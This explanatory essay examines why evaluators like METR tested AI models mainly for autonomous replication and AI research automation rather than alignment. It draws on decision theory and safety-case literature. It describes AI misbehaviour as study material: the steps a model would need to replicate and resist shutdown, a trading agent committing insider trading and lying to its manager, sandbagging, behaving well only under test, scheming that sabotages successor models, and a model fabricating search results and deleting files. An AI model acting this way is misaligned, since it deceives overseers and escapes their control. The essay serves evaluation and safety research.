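# What evaluators' focus on autonomous replication and AI research automation reveals about how hard they think alignment is

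## What evaluators test for, and four explanations of their choice

Several organizations, called evaluators, test the most advanced AI models for signs that they could cause a catastrophe. The tests are called evaluations, and the models are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Evaluators usually run a model as an agent, meaning that software around it lets it execute code, browse the web and work toward a goal in multiple steps.

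From 2022 to 2024 METR, one of the best-known evaluators, mostly tested whether models could copy themselves, do AI research and finish long tasks. It gave less attention to misuse, which is harm that people do with a model's help, and to whether models were misaligned, which means pursuing goals that their developers and users did not intend. Alignment is the work of preventing misalignment.

METR's founders feared misalignment. On its first homepage, the group, then called ARC Evals, said it was "very plausible" that AI systems could end up misaligned. Yet it mostly measured what models could do, and left what they tend to do for later. Its staff may have thought misalignment was too hard to test for, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

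### The evaluators

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It began as ARC Evals, a small project that Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center, and by early 2024 it was independent and had its present name.

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models on the public's behalf. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office. Apollo Research (2023), a London organization, announced its launch in May 2023 with a focus on deceptive models, which appear aligned but are not.

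### Capability and alignment evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, from alignment evaluations, or propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends or tries to do.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an example of each. In METR's capability test, testers told an agent to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered as the target. The agent made a plan, in one run researched the student accurately, and drafted a convincing email. It then failed to finish setting up an email account to send the message from, or a fake university website to collect the password. Because the testers ordered the theft, the result is evidence only about the model's skill, not about whether it would phish anyone unasked.

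Apollo Research built the alignment example, in which a model managed a stock portfolio for a fictional company in a simulated text environment. The model knew that insider trading was illegal. One simulated employee warned of looming bankruptcy, and another passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had had inside information. Nobody had told it to break the law or to lie. The institute cautioned that a single staged example cannot show how often models would behave this way in real use.

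Capability and alignment evaluations tend to fail in different ways. A capability evaluation can miss an ability the model has. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step considerably improved its performance. A model may also deliberately perform below its real ability, which the field calls sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations, because the model may behave well only during the test.

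### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain money and computers, run copies of itself and resist being shut down. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, added adaptation to new obstacles and named the whole cluster "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model that could do all of it would have to:

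- earn more than it spends on its own upkeep, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- rent computing power with the proceeds;
- install its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its supporting software on the new machines, and repair whatever breaks;
- adapt when a website closes, a spam filter tightens or a bank changes its identity checks;
- stay hidden, or secure itself well enough to survive attempts at shutdown.

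No laboratory can safely let a model try the whole sequence, so METR, then called ARC Evals, tested parts of it. The 2023 study used twelve tasks, including easy ones such as counting the dogs in a picture and harder ones such as the phishing attack and retraining a language model to handle longer texts. At each step, the model proposed an action, and the testers carried it out if it was safe and gave the model the result. If an action could do harm, the testers simulated its outcome. For example, they sent an email meant for a stranger to a researcher, who wrote the reply.

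Agents that ran on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest tasks. Failure is more informative than success here, because a model that cannot open a cloud account is unlikely to be able to replicate, while one that can may still fail at every later step. But failure is informative only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and ARC Evals said it had not yet fine-tuned models (given them extra training) to remove their weaknesses.

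ARC Evals cared about this ability because, it argued, if misaligned systems could also replicate and resist shutdown, nobody could easily put an upper limit on the damage. So a replication test measures a capability, but the reason for it is a worry about alignment. The ability would also matter if a person deliberately released a system that had it.

### AI R&D automation

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The main worry is speed. METR warns that events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious, and AI that improves AI is one way this could happen.

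The tests consist largely of research engineering problems with a measurable result. For example, in one eight-hour problem from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a slow Python program that replays stock trades. It must write custom code for a graphics chip so that the program runs 30 times faster and still does everything it did before. Making programs run fast on such chips is also a large part of the work of training AI models. The paper's task set includes RE-Bench, which has seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. To pass one, a model has to match the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

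Such problems leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. METR recently tried to test some of this work by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Meanwhile, the engineering problems are becoming too easy for models, which makes it hard to find the limits of a model's ability. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit. It relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and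 colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It is a general yardstick rather than a danger in itself. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours of work in all. For most tasks the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times; for 21 of them the researchers had to estimate it. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

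p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. For each model, the fit estimates β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

On this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons doubled roughly every seven months in between. At an 80% success rate rather than 50%, they were four to six times shorter, or about 18 to 28 minutes for o3. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at around a thirtieth of the 50% one, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates that high with any confidence.

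METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, and that a model that succeeds is typically several times faster. The hours do not measure how long a model can work unattended, though people often read them that way. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

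The comparison is also with someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

The estimates are rough. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, gives the example of a 4-hour-50-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. The error range for that estimate extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes. In notes on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. METR enlarged the task set in January 2026, but by May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

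### When the premise holds

This account of METR's priorities fits 2022 to 2024 well. Even during those years, it fits the other two evaluators less well, since the British institute's first agenda included misuse as well as autonomous systems, and Apollo Research started with deception. It also no longer fully describes METR, which now says that its research has "historically focused on measuring agent capabilities". By 2026, METR was also assessing whether agents might act against their developers' intentions, as in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The early choice is therefore the main one to explain.

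### What "alignment is hard" can mean

People who say that alignment is hard may be making any of three claims, and someone can hold one without the others.

Evaluators may mean that alignment is hard to achieve, in that developers try to train a model to have the intended goals and fail. ARC Evals took this possibility seriously and warned that superficial attempts at alignment could produce flattery or deception instead.

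Or they may mean that alignment is hard to verify. A developer could fully align a model and have no way to show it. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, because a good result has to hold across a very wide range of situations. They point out that a model may say it does not object to being shut down, but this is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

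The remaining claim is that misalignment is hard to detect, especially in a model that understands its situation and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Detection is a more modest goal than verification, because a single clear failure is enough to reveal a problem, as with the trading agent, while verification has to rule out every serious failure. Evaluators could therefore become good at catching misaligned models long before they could certify an aligned one. Apollo Research's founding statement described deception as a crucial part of many catastrophic scenarios, but called detecting it the "most tractable step" toward a solution.

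"Difficulty beliefs" here means views on any of these matters. Evaluators' choice of tests might reveal mainly their beliefs about detection, and to a lesser degree about verification, because people choose a test based on what they think they can learn from it. The choice is much more loosely linked to beliefs about achieving alignment. Someone who expected training to fail would have good reason to want alignment evaluations, provided the evaluations worked.

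### Four explanations

According to the detection explanation, evaluators measured capability because they thought misalignment was too hard to detect. A deceptive model might pass an alignment evaluation and falsely reassure everyone, whereas testers can at least push a model to demonstrate an ability. Of the four explanations, only this one treats the choice to test capability as a sign of pessimism about alignment.

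The sufficiency explanation starts from the inability argument. If a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, it is safe for now, whatever its goals are. ARC Evals gave "can't autonomously replicate" as an example of this argument. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb has the same structure. They assume a model is misused or misaligned, ask whether its abilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm, and if so, demand strong evidence that it is aligned.

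According to the demand explanation, evaluators choose what to test based on other people's priorities. They need money, an audience in government and access to unreleased models, so they measure what funders will pay for, what governments ask for or what AI companies will let them test.

The agreement explanation is that people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still accept the same trigger, a capability test result that obliges a company to add safeguards. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can agree to precautions that apply only once a model can replicate, and someone who thinks it is close gets a commitment in advance.

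More than one of these explanations can apply, even to a single person. A researcher at ARC Evals in 2023 could have doubted that alignment evaluations worked, thought them unnecessary for models that failed at simple tasks, and known that OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to have their models tested for replication.

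## What a choice of tests can and cannot show about beliefs

A researcher may spend a year writing replication tasks because they distrust alignment evaluations, because they think such evaluations are pointless for weak models, or because they cannot get the access to run them. Their choice of work alone does not show which reason applies. Economists and philosophers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem when trying to infer what people believe from the bets they accept.

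### Bets and beliefs

Suppose someone would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it stays dry. We would naturally conclude that she thinks rain is more likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a theorem on this idea. If a person's choices among bets satisfy certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she gave every event a probability and every prize a value, then picked the bet with the highest average value. Her choices also seemed to determine the probabilities uniquely, so that an observer could infer her beliefs from her bets.

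A person's bets reveal her beliefs only if money is worth the same to her whatever happens. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a country's politics who expects a candidate to win. She regards his victory as such a disaster that no payment would console her, so she has no reason to bet on him. An observer who judges by her bets will conclude that she expects him to lose.

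Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, put the best-known case to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is informed, and he thinks they are even. If money would mean half as much to him after her death, he will value a $100 bet on her death half as much as a $100 bet on her survival. An observer who assumes that money always means the same to him will conclude that he gives her a two-in-three chance of survival. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the observer will conclude that he is certain she will live. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from them.

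Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value (utility) of a prize depends on which state of the world comes about. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the algebra:

p · u = q · (p/q · u)

Here p is the probability that a person gives an event, u is the value to her of a prize if the event happens, and q is any other probability above zero. Her choices depend on the product pu, which stays the same if an observer replaces p with q and u with pu/q. Suppose, for example, that she is indifferent between winning a sum if an event happens and winning it if the event does not happen. She may think the chances are even, or she may give the event one chance in three and value money twice as much if it happens, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

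### From bets to tests

The choice of a test has a similar structure, with more unknowns. Roughly, a test is worth the chance that it gives a reliable answer, times the value of that answer, minus the cost of running it. Suppose four evaluators choose between a capability test and an alignment test, and score them with invented numbers:

- Ana gives the alignment test a 0.2 chance of a reliable answer and values the answer at 10, so the test is worth 2. The capability test is worth 3.
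- Ben gives the alignment test a 0.8 chance of a reliable answer, but for a model this weak he values the answer at only 2.5. The alignment test is again worth 2, and the capability test 3.
- Carla agrees with Ben about the chance and with Ana about the value, which makes 8. But no funder will pay for the alignment test and no company will give her the access it needs. She puts the cost of overcoming this at 6, which leaves 2, against 3 for the capability test.
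- Dev also scores the alignment test at 8 and has no trouble with money or access. He scores the capability test at 9, because several companies have promised to act on its result and none has promised to act on the other.

All four run the capability test, but only Ana thinks misalignment is too hard to detect. They illustrate, in order, the detection, sufficiency, demand and agreement explanations.

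A choice of tests can also reflect an evaluator's skills. In the 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder told Daniel Filan that METR did little on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because other groups had more expertise in them. Filan suggested that testing AI research ability has another advantage, because the people who understand the task also understand the models. METR's small effort on biological weapons did not mean it thought them harmless, since Barnes also said that others should definitely be testing for such dangers. The small effort on alignment evaluations is no more reliable as evidence of a belief about alignment.

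One remedy is to ask people what they believe. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should ask people for their expectations as probabilities, because observed choices are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. An estimate recorded in 2022 of the chance that an alignment test would catch a deceptive model would be better evidence than a great deal of inference from METR's task list. But statements have problems too, because evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR acknowledges that it left some unflattering claims out of its 2026 risk report, where they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with companies.

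Choices also become more informative when people can influence the outcome. How much Mr. Smith would pay for a better surgeon depends on how much he minds losing his wife, which we can't learn from his bets alone. Some decision theorists think choices can separate beliefs from values only in situations like this. Baccelli disputes that these are the only such situations, but not that they can help. Evaluators are in a similar position, since research can make detection more reliable. An organization that thinks detection is hopeless has little reason to fund that research, while one that thinks detection is hard but can be improved may spend a lot on it.

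Watching the same people as circumstances change also helps. If models become dangerous, Ben will value an alignment result more. If he values it at 10, his score for the test rises from 2 to 8, and he switches to it. Ana already valued the result at 10, so she has no new reason to switch until the tests improve.

### The risk formula

Why might Ben value an alignment result so little? Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from scheming, which is a model's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, into three probabilities. They multiply the chance that a model can scheme by the chance that it will if it can, and then by the chance that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. A slightly simpler version puts everything about ability into one factor:

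chance of harm = chance the model is able × chance it tries if able × chance it is not stopped if it tries

METR's 2026 risk report has a similar division into means, motive and opportunity.

Leave the last factor at 1, as if nobody were monitoring the model or could shut it down. The chance of harm is then:

| | Chance of trying: 0.01 | Chance of trying: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of ability: 0.01** | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
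| **Chance of ability: 0.9** | 0.009 | 0.9 |

Going from almost certainly harmless intentions to certainly harmful ones changes the risk by less than one percentage point for the weak model and by about 89 points for the capable one. While models are weak, starting with capability tests is therefore a better use of effort, whether an evaluator thinks misalignment is nearly inevitable or far-fetched.

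However, this argument also relies on the judgment that, for a weak model, low ability is easier to demonstrate than good intentions. The factors are multiplied, so an evaluator who could show that the chance of trying was 0.01 would also cap the risk at 0.01, however able the model was. Balesni and colleagues made this judgment explicitly. They kept the chance of trying in their formula, but wrote that the science of alignment arguments was "too nascent" for alignment to be a core safety argument. The sufficiency explanation therefore requires evaluators to think that alignment tests are less reliable than capability tests on weak models, but it does not require them to think that alignment tests cannot work.

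Another reason to prefer evidence of inability, unrelated to detection, is that models can be stolen. A thief can retrain a well-intentioned model to be malicious, but a model that cannot do serious harm even after retraining remains safe when stolen.

How weak a model must be before evaluators can ignore its intentions depends on how much risk people will accept. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of a limit on the chance that a deployed system causes a catastrophe. Under that limit, evaluators can ignore intentions only if the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe is below 0.1%. If that chance is 1%, the chance that the model would try must also be below 10%.

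### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. This inability argument is one kind of safety case, which is a type of structured argument, also used in other industries, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They compare the model to a robber and the catastrophe to the theft of a diamond. The inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe from him even if nobody guards it.

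In full, the argument makes six claims:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The team has designed safe "proxy tasks" that the model would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of these strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it on them, for instance by training it on demonstrations by people.
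4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
5. The model will still be unable to do the tasks as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding dangerous strategies as malicious users and the model would be.

One proxy task for autonomous replication would be to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

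Each claim can fail. The developer must argue that users will not find a much better way to run the model than the red team did. Balesni and colleagues add that the evaluators' list of dangerous abilities must be complete, and that the tasks must cover the whole list and resemble real conditions closely enough for failure on them to predict failure elsewhere. They know of no agreed procedure for checking that the list is complete. A developer also cannot rely on its model having no bank account or server, since a sufficiently autonomous model could get them for itself.

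Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If a model fails much easier versions of a dangerous task as well as the task itself, moderate errors in the tests matter less. Evaluators can create a similar margin by helping the model. Barnes told Filan that in ARC Evals' work on GPT-4, people operated the browser for the model because she and her colleagues expected developers to fix its trouble with websites soon. The model then failed for other reasons, which was more informative than watching it fail every task at the same web page.

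Sandbagging is a harder problem because it makes the result of a capability test depend on the model's goals. The main countermeasure that Balesni and colleagues discuss is to train the model on examples of the best possible behavior on tasks just like those in the test. A model that performs well on the training tasks will have difficulty feigning incompetence on near-identical ones. But a long task can take the model into situations that the examples do not cover. The examples may also teach an inferior method. If the examples use algebra for physics problems that the model would have solved better by writing a simulation, the training will hide some of its ability.

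Barnes did not think the models of 2024 were deliberately sandbagging. To do so, they would have needed much more advanced reasoning internally, while producing a single word or fragment, than they could manage when writing out their thoughts at length. Either this ability would have had to appear in one sudden jump, or earlier, weaker models would have had to hide it too, and she found both implausible. She expected sandbagging to become more plausible in future models.

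This complicates the detection explanation. An evaluator who believes a deceptive model could pass any alignment test has reason to fear that it could also fail a capability test on purpose, so capability tests don't fully avoid the problem. But evaluators can train a model on demonstrations of an ability, and if it then performs well, they know it has that ability. They have no equivalent way to reveal a hidden goal. An evaluator could therefore hold the detection view consistently, provided she trusted fine-tuning much more than observation of the model's behavior.

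Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from capability tests as practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to more powerful systems. They reasoned that a model able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also replicate at a profit. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing a catastrophe (a control argument), and later that the model would not cause one even if it could (a trustworthiness argument). They expected developers to eventually rely on the judgment of trustworthy AI advisors.

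Other 2024 work on safety cases also began with inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates a possible safety case for a then-current model with an inability argument, which it breaks down into dangerous capabilities the model must be shown to lack. Balesni and colleagues observed that AI developers were relying mainly on inability to argue that their systems were safe. Starting with capabilities was therefore normal at the time, and researchers wrote that they expected inability arguments to stop being enough.

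This literature does not always distinguish clearly between ability and intention. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists training a model to refuse dangerous instructions as an example of a capability-based argument. But a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it, and someone who steals the model may be able to train the refusals away. An argument from refusals is about what the model tends to do, so it needs evidence from alignment evaluations.

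### What replication and AI R&D tests presuppose

The choice of which capabilities to measure may reveal more about evaluators' beliefs than the choice to measure capability at all. Replication tests matter most to someone who thinks misalignment has a real chance of happening, but a thief or a careless user could also set a model loose. Barnes told Filan that a small group might get hold of a model and tell it to take over as many computers as it could, and METR wanted to know when a model could plausibly succeed.

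Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that someone deliberately sets a capable model loose. An optimist who sees no chance of a model escaping because it is misaligned still sees a 5% chance that the ability to replicate gets used. A pessimist who sees an independent 50% chance of such an escape puts the total at 52.5%, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. A replication test is about ten times as useful to the pessimist, but the optimist also has a reason to run it. The decision to test for replication is therefore some evidence that an evaluator feared misalignment, but it isn't evidence that the evaluator thought misalignment was hard to detect.

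Barnes gave another reason for METR's focus. She wanted to find the earliest or easiest way models could become very destructive, and expected that at first they would need money, notes and many copies of themselves to be dangerous. One test of autonomy could therefore cover the early stages of many threats. She also pointed out that a model that could gather large resources or improve itself could search for its own hidden abilities more thoroughly than any evaluator had. Once a model could do that, its failure on an earlier test of bioweapon skills would offer little reassurance.

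AI R&D automation is even less tied to misalignment. Someone who expected every model to do exactly what its user wanted could still worry that rapid progress would give criminals or hostile governments dangerous tools before anyone had prepared. Barnes said that if models could substantially accelerate AI research, any other risk might arrive very quickly, and that a thief could use a stolen model to get to the same point. She thought it was a "type error" to call this a threat in its own right, though colleagues disagreed. For her, it was partly a way to work out how early developers would need to stop or add precautions.

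Misalignment is also part of the concern. Balesni and colleagues describe a scheming model that does research inside an AI company and secretly corrupts its successor's training data or produces subtly flawed safety research. But the two concerns can be assessed separately. METR (2026), for example, published a review in May devoted to the section of an Anthropic report on risks from automated R&D. Capability thresholds can also serve people who are mainly concerned with misuse. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes safeguards depend on what models can do, had so far come into force primarily because of concerns about misuse by people.

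### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an observation should change an observer's mind. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies each probability by how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true (its likelihood), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are all invented, and the example assumes that exactly one of the four explanations was the main reason for an evaluator's choice, even though the others may have contributed.

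| | Detection | Sufficiency | Demand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of "chose capability tests" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability after this observation | 25% | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Likelihood of "turned to alignment once models became able" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability after both observations | 15% | 44% | 21% | 20% |

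The choice of capability tests hardly changes the probabilities of the four explanations, since each was proposed to account for that choice and makes it likely. The later turn to alignment changes them considerably. Its likelihood is 0.8 under sufficiency, which implies that evaluators will need evidence about a model's intentions as soon as they can no longer show that it is incapable. The likelihood is 0.3 under detection because people who thought alignment tests unreliable would need some other reason to start relying on them. Demand falls in between because funders and governments might or might not ask for the change, as does agreement, because a capability trigger can remain useful to people who disagree.

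The result depends heavily on these likelihoods. If the turn to alignment is equally likely under all four explanations, whether at 0.3 or at 0.8, the probabilities stay at 25%, 28%, 22% and 25%. The 0.3 for detection is also debatable, because someone who once distrusted detection methods might well turn to alignment tests if those methods improved greatly while models were becoming capable. Raising it to 0.8 gives detection 32% and sufficiency 35%, which is nearly a tie.

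The 15% is the chance that evaluators made their choice mainly because they thought misalignment was hard to detect, not the chance that they held that belief. An evaluator could be deeply pessimistic about detection and still work on capability mainly because the models she was testing could not open an email account.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Stronger evidence has to come from observations that are more likely under one explanation than another. The dates of plans, grants and government requests help establish what could have caused what, although an evaluator may have written a plan in anticipation of money that arrived later. Reasons given in private, or before an evaluator had an audience to persuade, deserve more weight than later public ones. Comparing evaluators that shared funders but chose different tests is also useful, because funding alone can't easily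 explain the difference.

The last two rows of the table could be the most informative, but only if better detection methods and dangerous abilities arrived at different times. If they arrived together, an evaluator that started testing alignment could have been responding to either.

| What to look at | Detection | Sufficiency | Demand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of plans and money | Doubts about alignment tests appear before the choice of capability tests, whatever the funding | Plans to test capability first and alignment later appear before large grants or government requests | Grants, requests or offers of access come first, and plans follow them | Plans for shared triggers appear early, together with efforts to get companies to adopt them |
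| Reasons given | Alignment tests would give false reassurance | Current models are too weak to do serious harm, whatever their goals | Funders, governments or companies want these results, or allow only these tests | People with different views of the danger can accept the same trigger |
| Choices of evaluators with the same funders | They differ according to how well each thinks detection works | Most put capability first while models are weak, and any early alignment work is preparation for stronger ones | They choose similar tests, unless the funders want a division of labor | Those that help write company commitments favor capability tests, and others need not |
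| Response to better detection methods | They take up alignment tests soon, even for weak models | They change little until models become able | They change when funders, governments or companies ask | They change when the methods also convince people who doubt the danger |
| Conduct once inability no longer holds | They rely on safeguards and avoid relying on alignment tests, unless detection has improved | They turn to evidence about alignment and safeguards | They follow new requests, money and access | They keep capability triggers and negotiate over which safeguards should follow |

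## What evaluators have said about their reasons and about alignment

Most public statements about METR's reasons come from Beth Barnes, who has explained them repeatedly since 2022. The group was then a handful of people inside the Alignment Research Center, with no well-known results and few promises to defend. What she and her colleagues said at that time deserves more weight than her later recollections as the founder of an established organization.

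### The plan in 2022

In 2022, some months before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team advertised for a researcher and a software engineer. Barnes ran the project and reported to Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, advised the project.

The team put capability tests first but wrote that "in the future we'll probably focus more on designing evaluations for alignment." It wanted AI companies to adopt a rule that once a company's model reached a certain capability threshold, the company would not train a larger one until it had also reached an alignment threshold. Following this rule would require a way to measure alignment, so the plan made sense only if the team thought alignment tests were achievable. The team also expected that working out what to measure would clarify what the alignment problem was.

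The detection explanation also has some support, because the team described alignment, deception and agency as harder to define precisely than the abilities it was already testing. That may be part of the reason tests for them came later, though starting with the easier tests doesn't necessarily mean thinking the harder ones are impossible.

The capability work began with a worry about AI systems' goals. The team had built software that let models of the GPT-3 family act as agents. At each step the model proposed several actions, and either a person or the model chose one. The team then looked for what stopped the models from gaining power, for example by stealing their own weights, earning money and renting servers. It hoped to catch AI systems "trying to take over the world" while they were still too weak to do it.

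The job advertisement was meant to attract readers who already worried about misalignment and would have liked the promise of alignment work. The team also warned that it was unsure its approach was right and expected to change direction often. So the advertisement's sentence about future alignment evaluations is better evidence of what the team thought possible in 2022 than of a firm plan.

### Why replication came first

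Barnes gave her reasons at more length in a talk in early 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out. She started with how a catastrophic AI system might come to exist, probably without anyone intending it. The developers might wrongly believe the system was safe, or they might know it was risky but fear that a rival was about to do something worse. Good tests would correct the false belief about safety. They could also ease the pressure from rivals if companies agreed in advance what each would do when a model reached a given result.

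She chose replication as the first target for two reasons. It was a stage in many plausible catastrophes involving the next few generations of models. It could begin with stolen weights, or with an agent that nobody noticed among a company's millions of customers. Replication also seemed likely to come before other dangers. A model should be able to make a small change to the program it is running in, without breaking it, before it can rapidly redesign itself.

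Models could not yet do that. Barnes's team tested text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's most capable public models at the time, on a task of this kind. It had to change its own supporting software so that its instructions included a reminder of how much more text it could handle. The first copy of the model reasonably delegated to a second copy the job of finding where the code already dealt with this. The second copy's search of the file returned nothing, but it made up some matches and summarized them for the first copy. In other runs the model quite often deleted every file on the server, which ended the attempt. Barnes thought extra training might fix the invented search results, but not the general confusion.

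She named two dangers that the replication tests did not cover. A model with narrow scientific skill could help someone build a biological weapon even if it was a poor agent, and a chatbot with a huge number of users could influence them all in the same direction. She said her team left these dangers to other groups that were already thinking about them, because it lacked the capacity to do more, though it would have liked to.

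Barnes then brought up the absence of alignment herself, saying that people often asked her about it. She answered that alignment played no part in the case for believing that current models were safe. When the team tried to get text-davinci-003 to do dangerous things, the model tried and failed rather than refusing, and its failure was the only reassurance. This is the sufficiency explanation, and Barnes, who made the choice, gave it before METR was well known.

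She expected alignment to matter later, once capable models declined to do harm and people wanted to rely on that. Testers would then have to ask whether they had covered all the circumstances in which a model might behave differently, and whether it was only pretending. She suggested several ways to start:

- Testers could search deliberately for situations in which the model misbehaves.
- They could ask the easier question of whether the model has the abilities that sustained deception would need. She thought a negative answer would be enough for a while.
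- They could compare versions of the model saved at short intervals during training, and investigate if an ability suddenly disappeared.

She said the task seemed difficult overall but not "doomed". Her audience would have sympathized with a speaker who thought deception was undetectable, so she had little reason to hide that view if she held it. But she was also recruiting, which gave her a reason to make future work sound feasible.

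Barnes gave the agreement explanation in the same talk. She argued that some disputes between safety researchers and AI companies came from different expectations about how soon models would become dangerous and how hard alignment would be. A company that did not expect a warning sign might readily promise to act if one appeared. She also hoped to have standards ready for regulators to adopt.

However, the capability tests of early 2023 were not yet as neutral as such a promise requires. People simulated some outcomes, helped the model past some of its mistakes, and had to judge whether certain tasks had succeeded. Barnes thought the subjectivity of these judgments was a particular problem for governance, because auditors might go easier on companies they liked.

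Her hopes for the whole effort were modest. Tests and agreements might give researchers something like a year, when models were very capable, to use those models for alignment research. A year is worth a lot only to someone who thinks alignment research can make progress in that time.

### A trigger for people who disagree

ARC Evals (now METR) published its main argument for conditional commitments, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in September 2023. The paper describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop until those protections improved. A good policy has five parts: limits on capability, the protections required, procedures for testing, a planned response if a model passes a limit, and a way for outsiders to check that the company complies.

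The document openly makes the argument behind the agreement explanation, which is that people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry should each expect a rule tied to test results to lead to roughly the outcome they think is correct.

The 2022 advertisement already contained the basic rule, and Barnes later told Filan that since about late 2022 she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been discussing what companies should commit to. They first considered asking companies for a safety case that someone would review, then a detailed standard prescribing particular safeguards. The standard became either too complicated or too strict because companies differed so much. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, while OpenAI would have had to build something similar from scratch. They settled on letting each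 company set its own limits and relied on outside pressure to make those limits stricter.

The argument works only if the tests are accurate, as METR acknowledged. It said there was no guarantee that anyone could build tests that reliably gave early warning without constant false alarms. Worried people would care most about missed warnings, and skeptics about false alarms.

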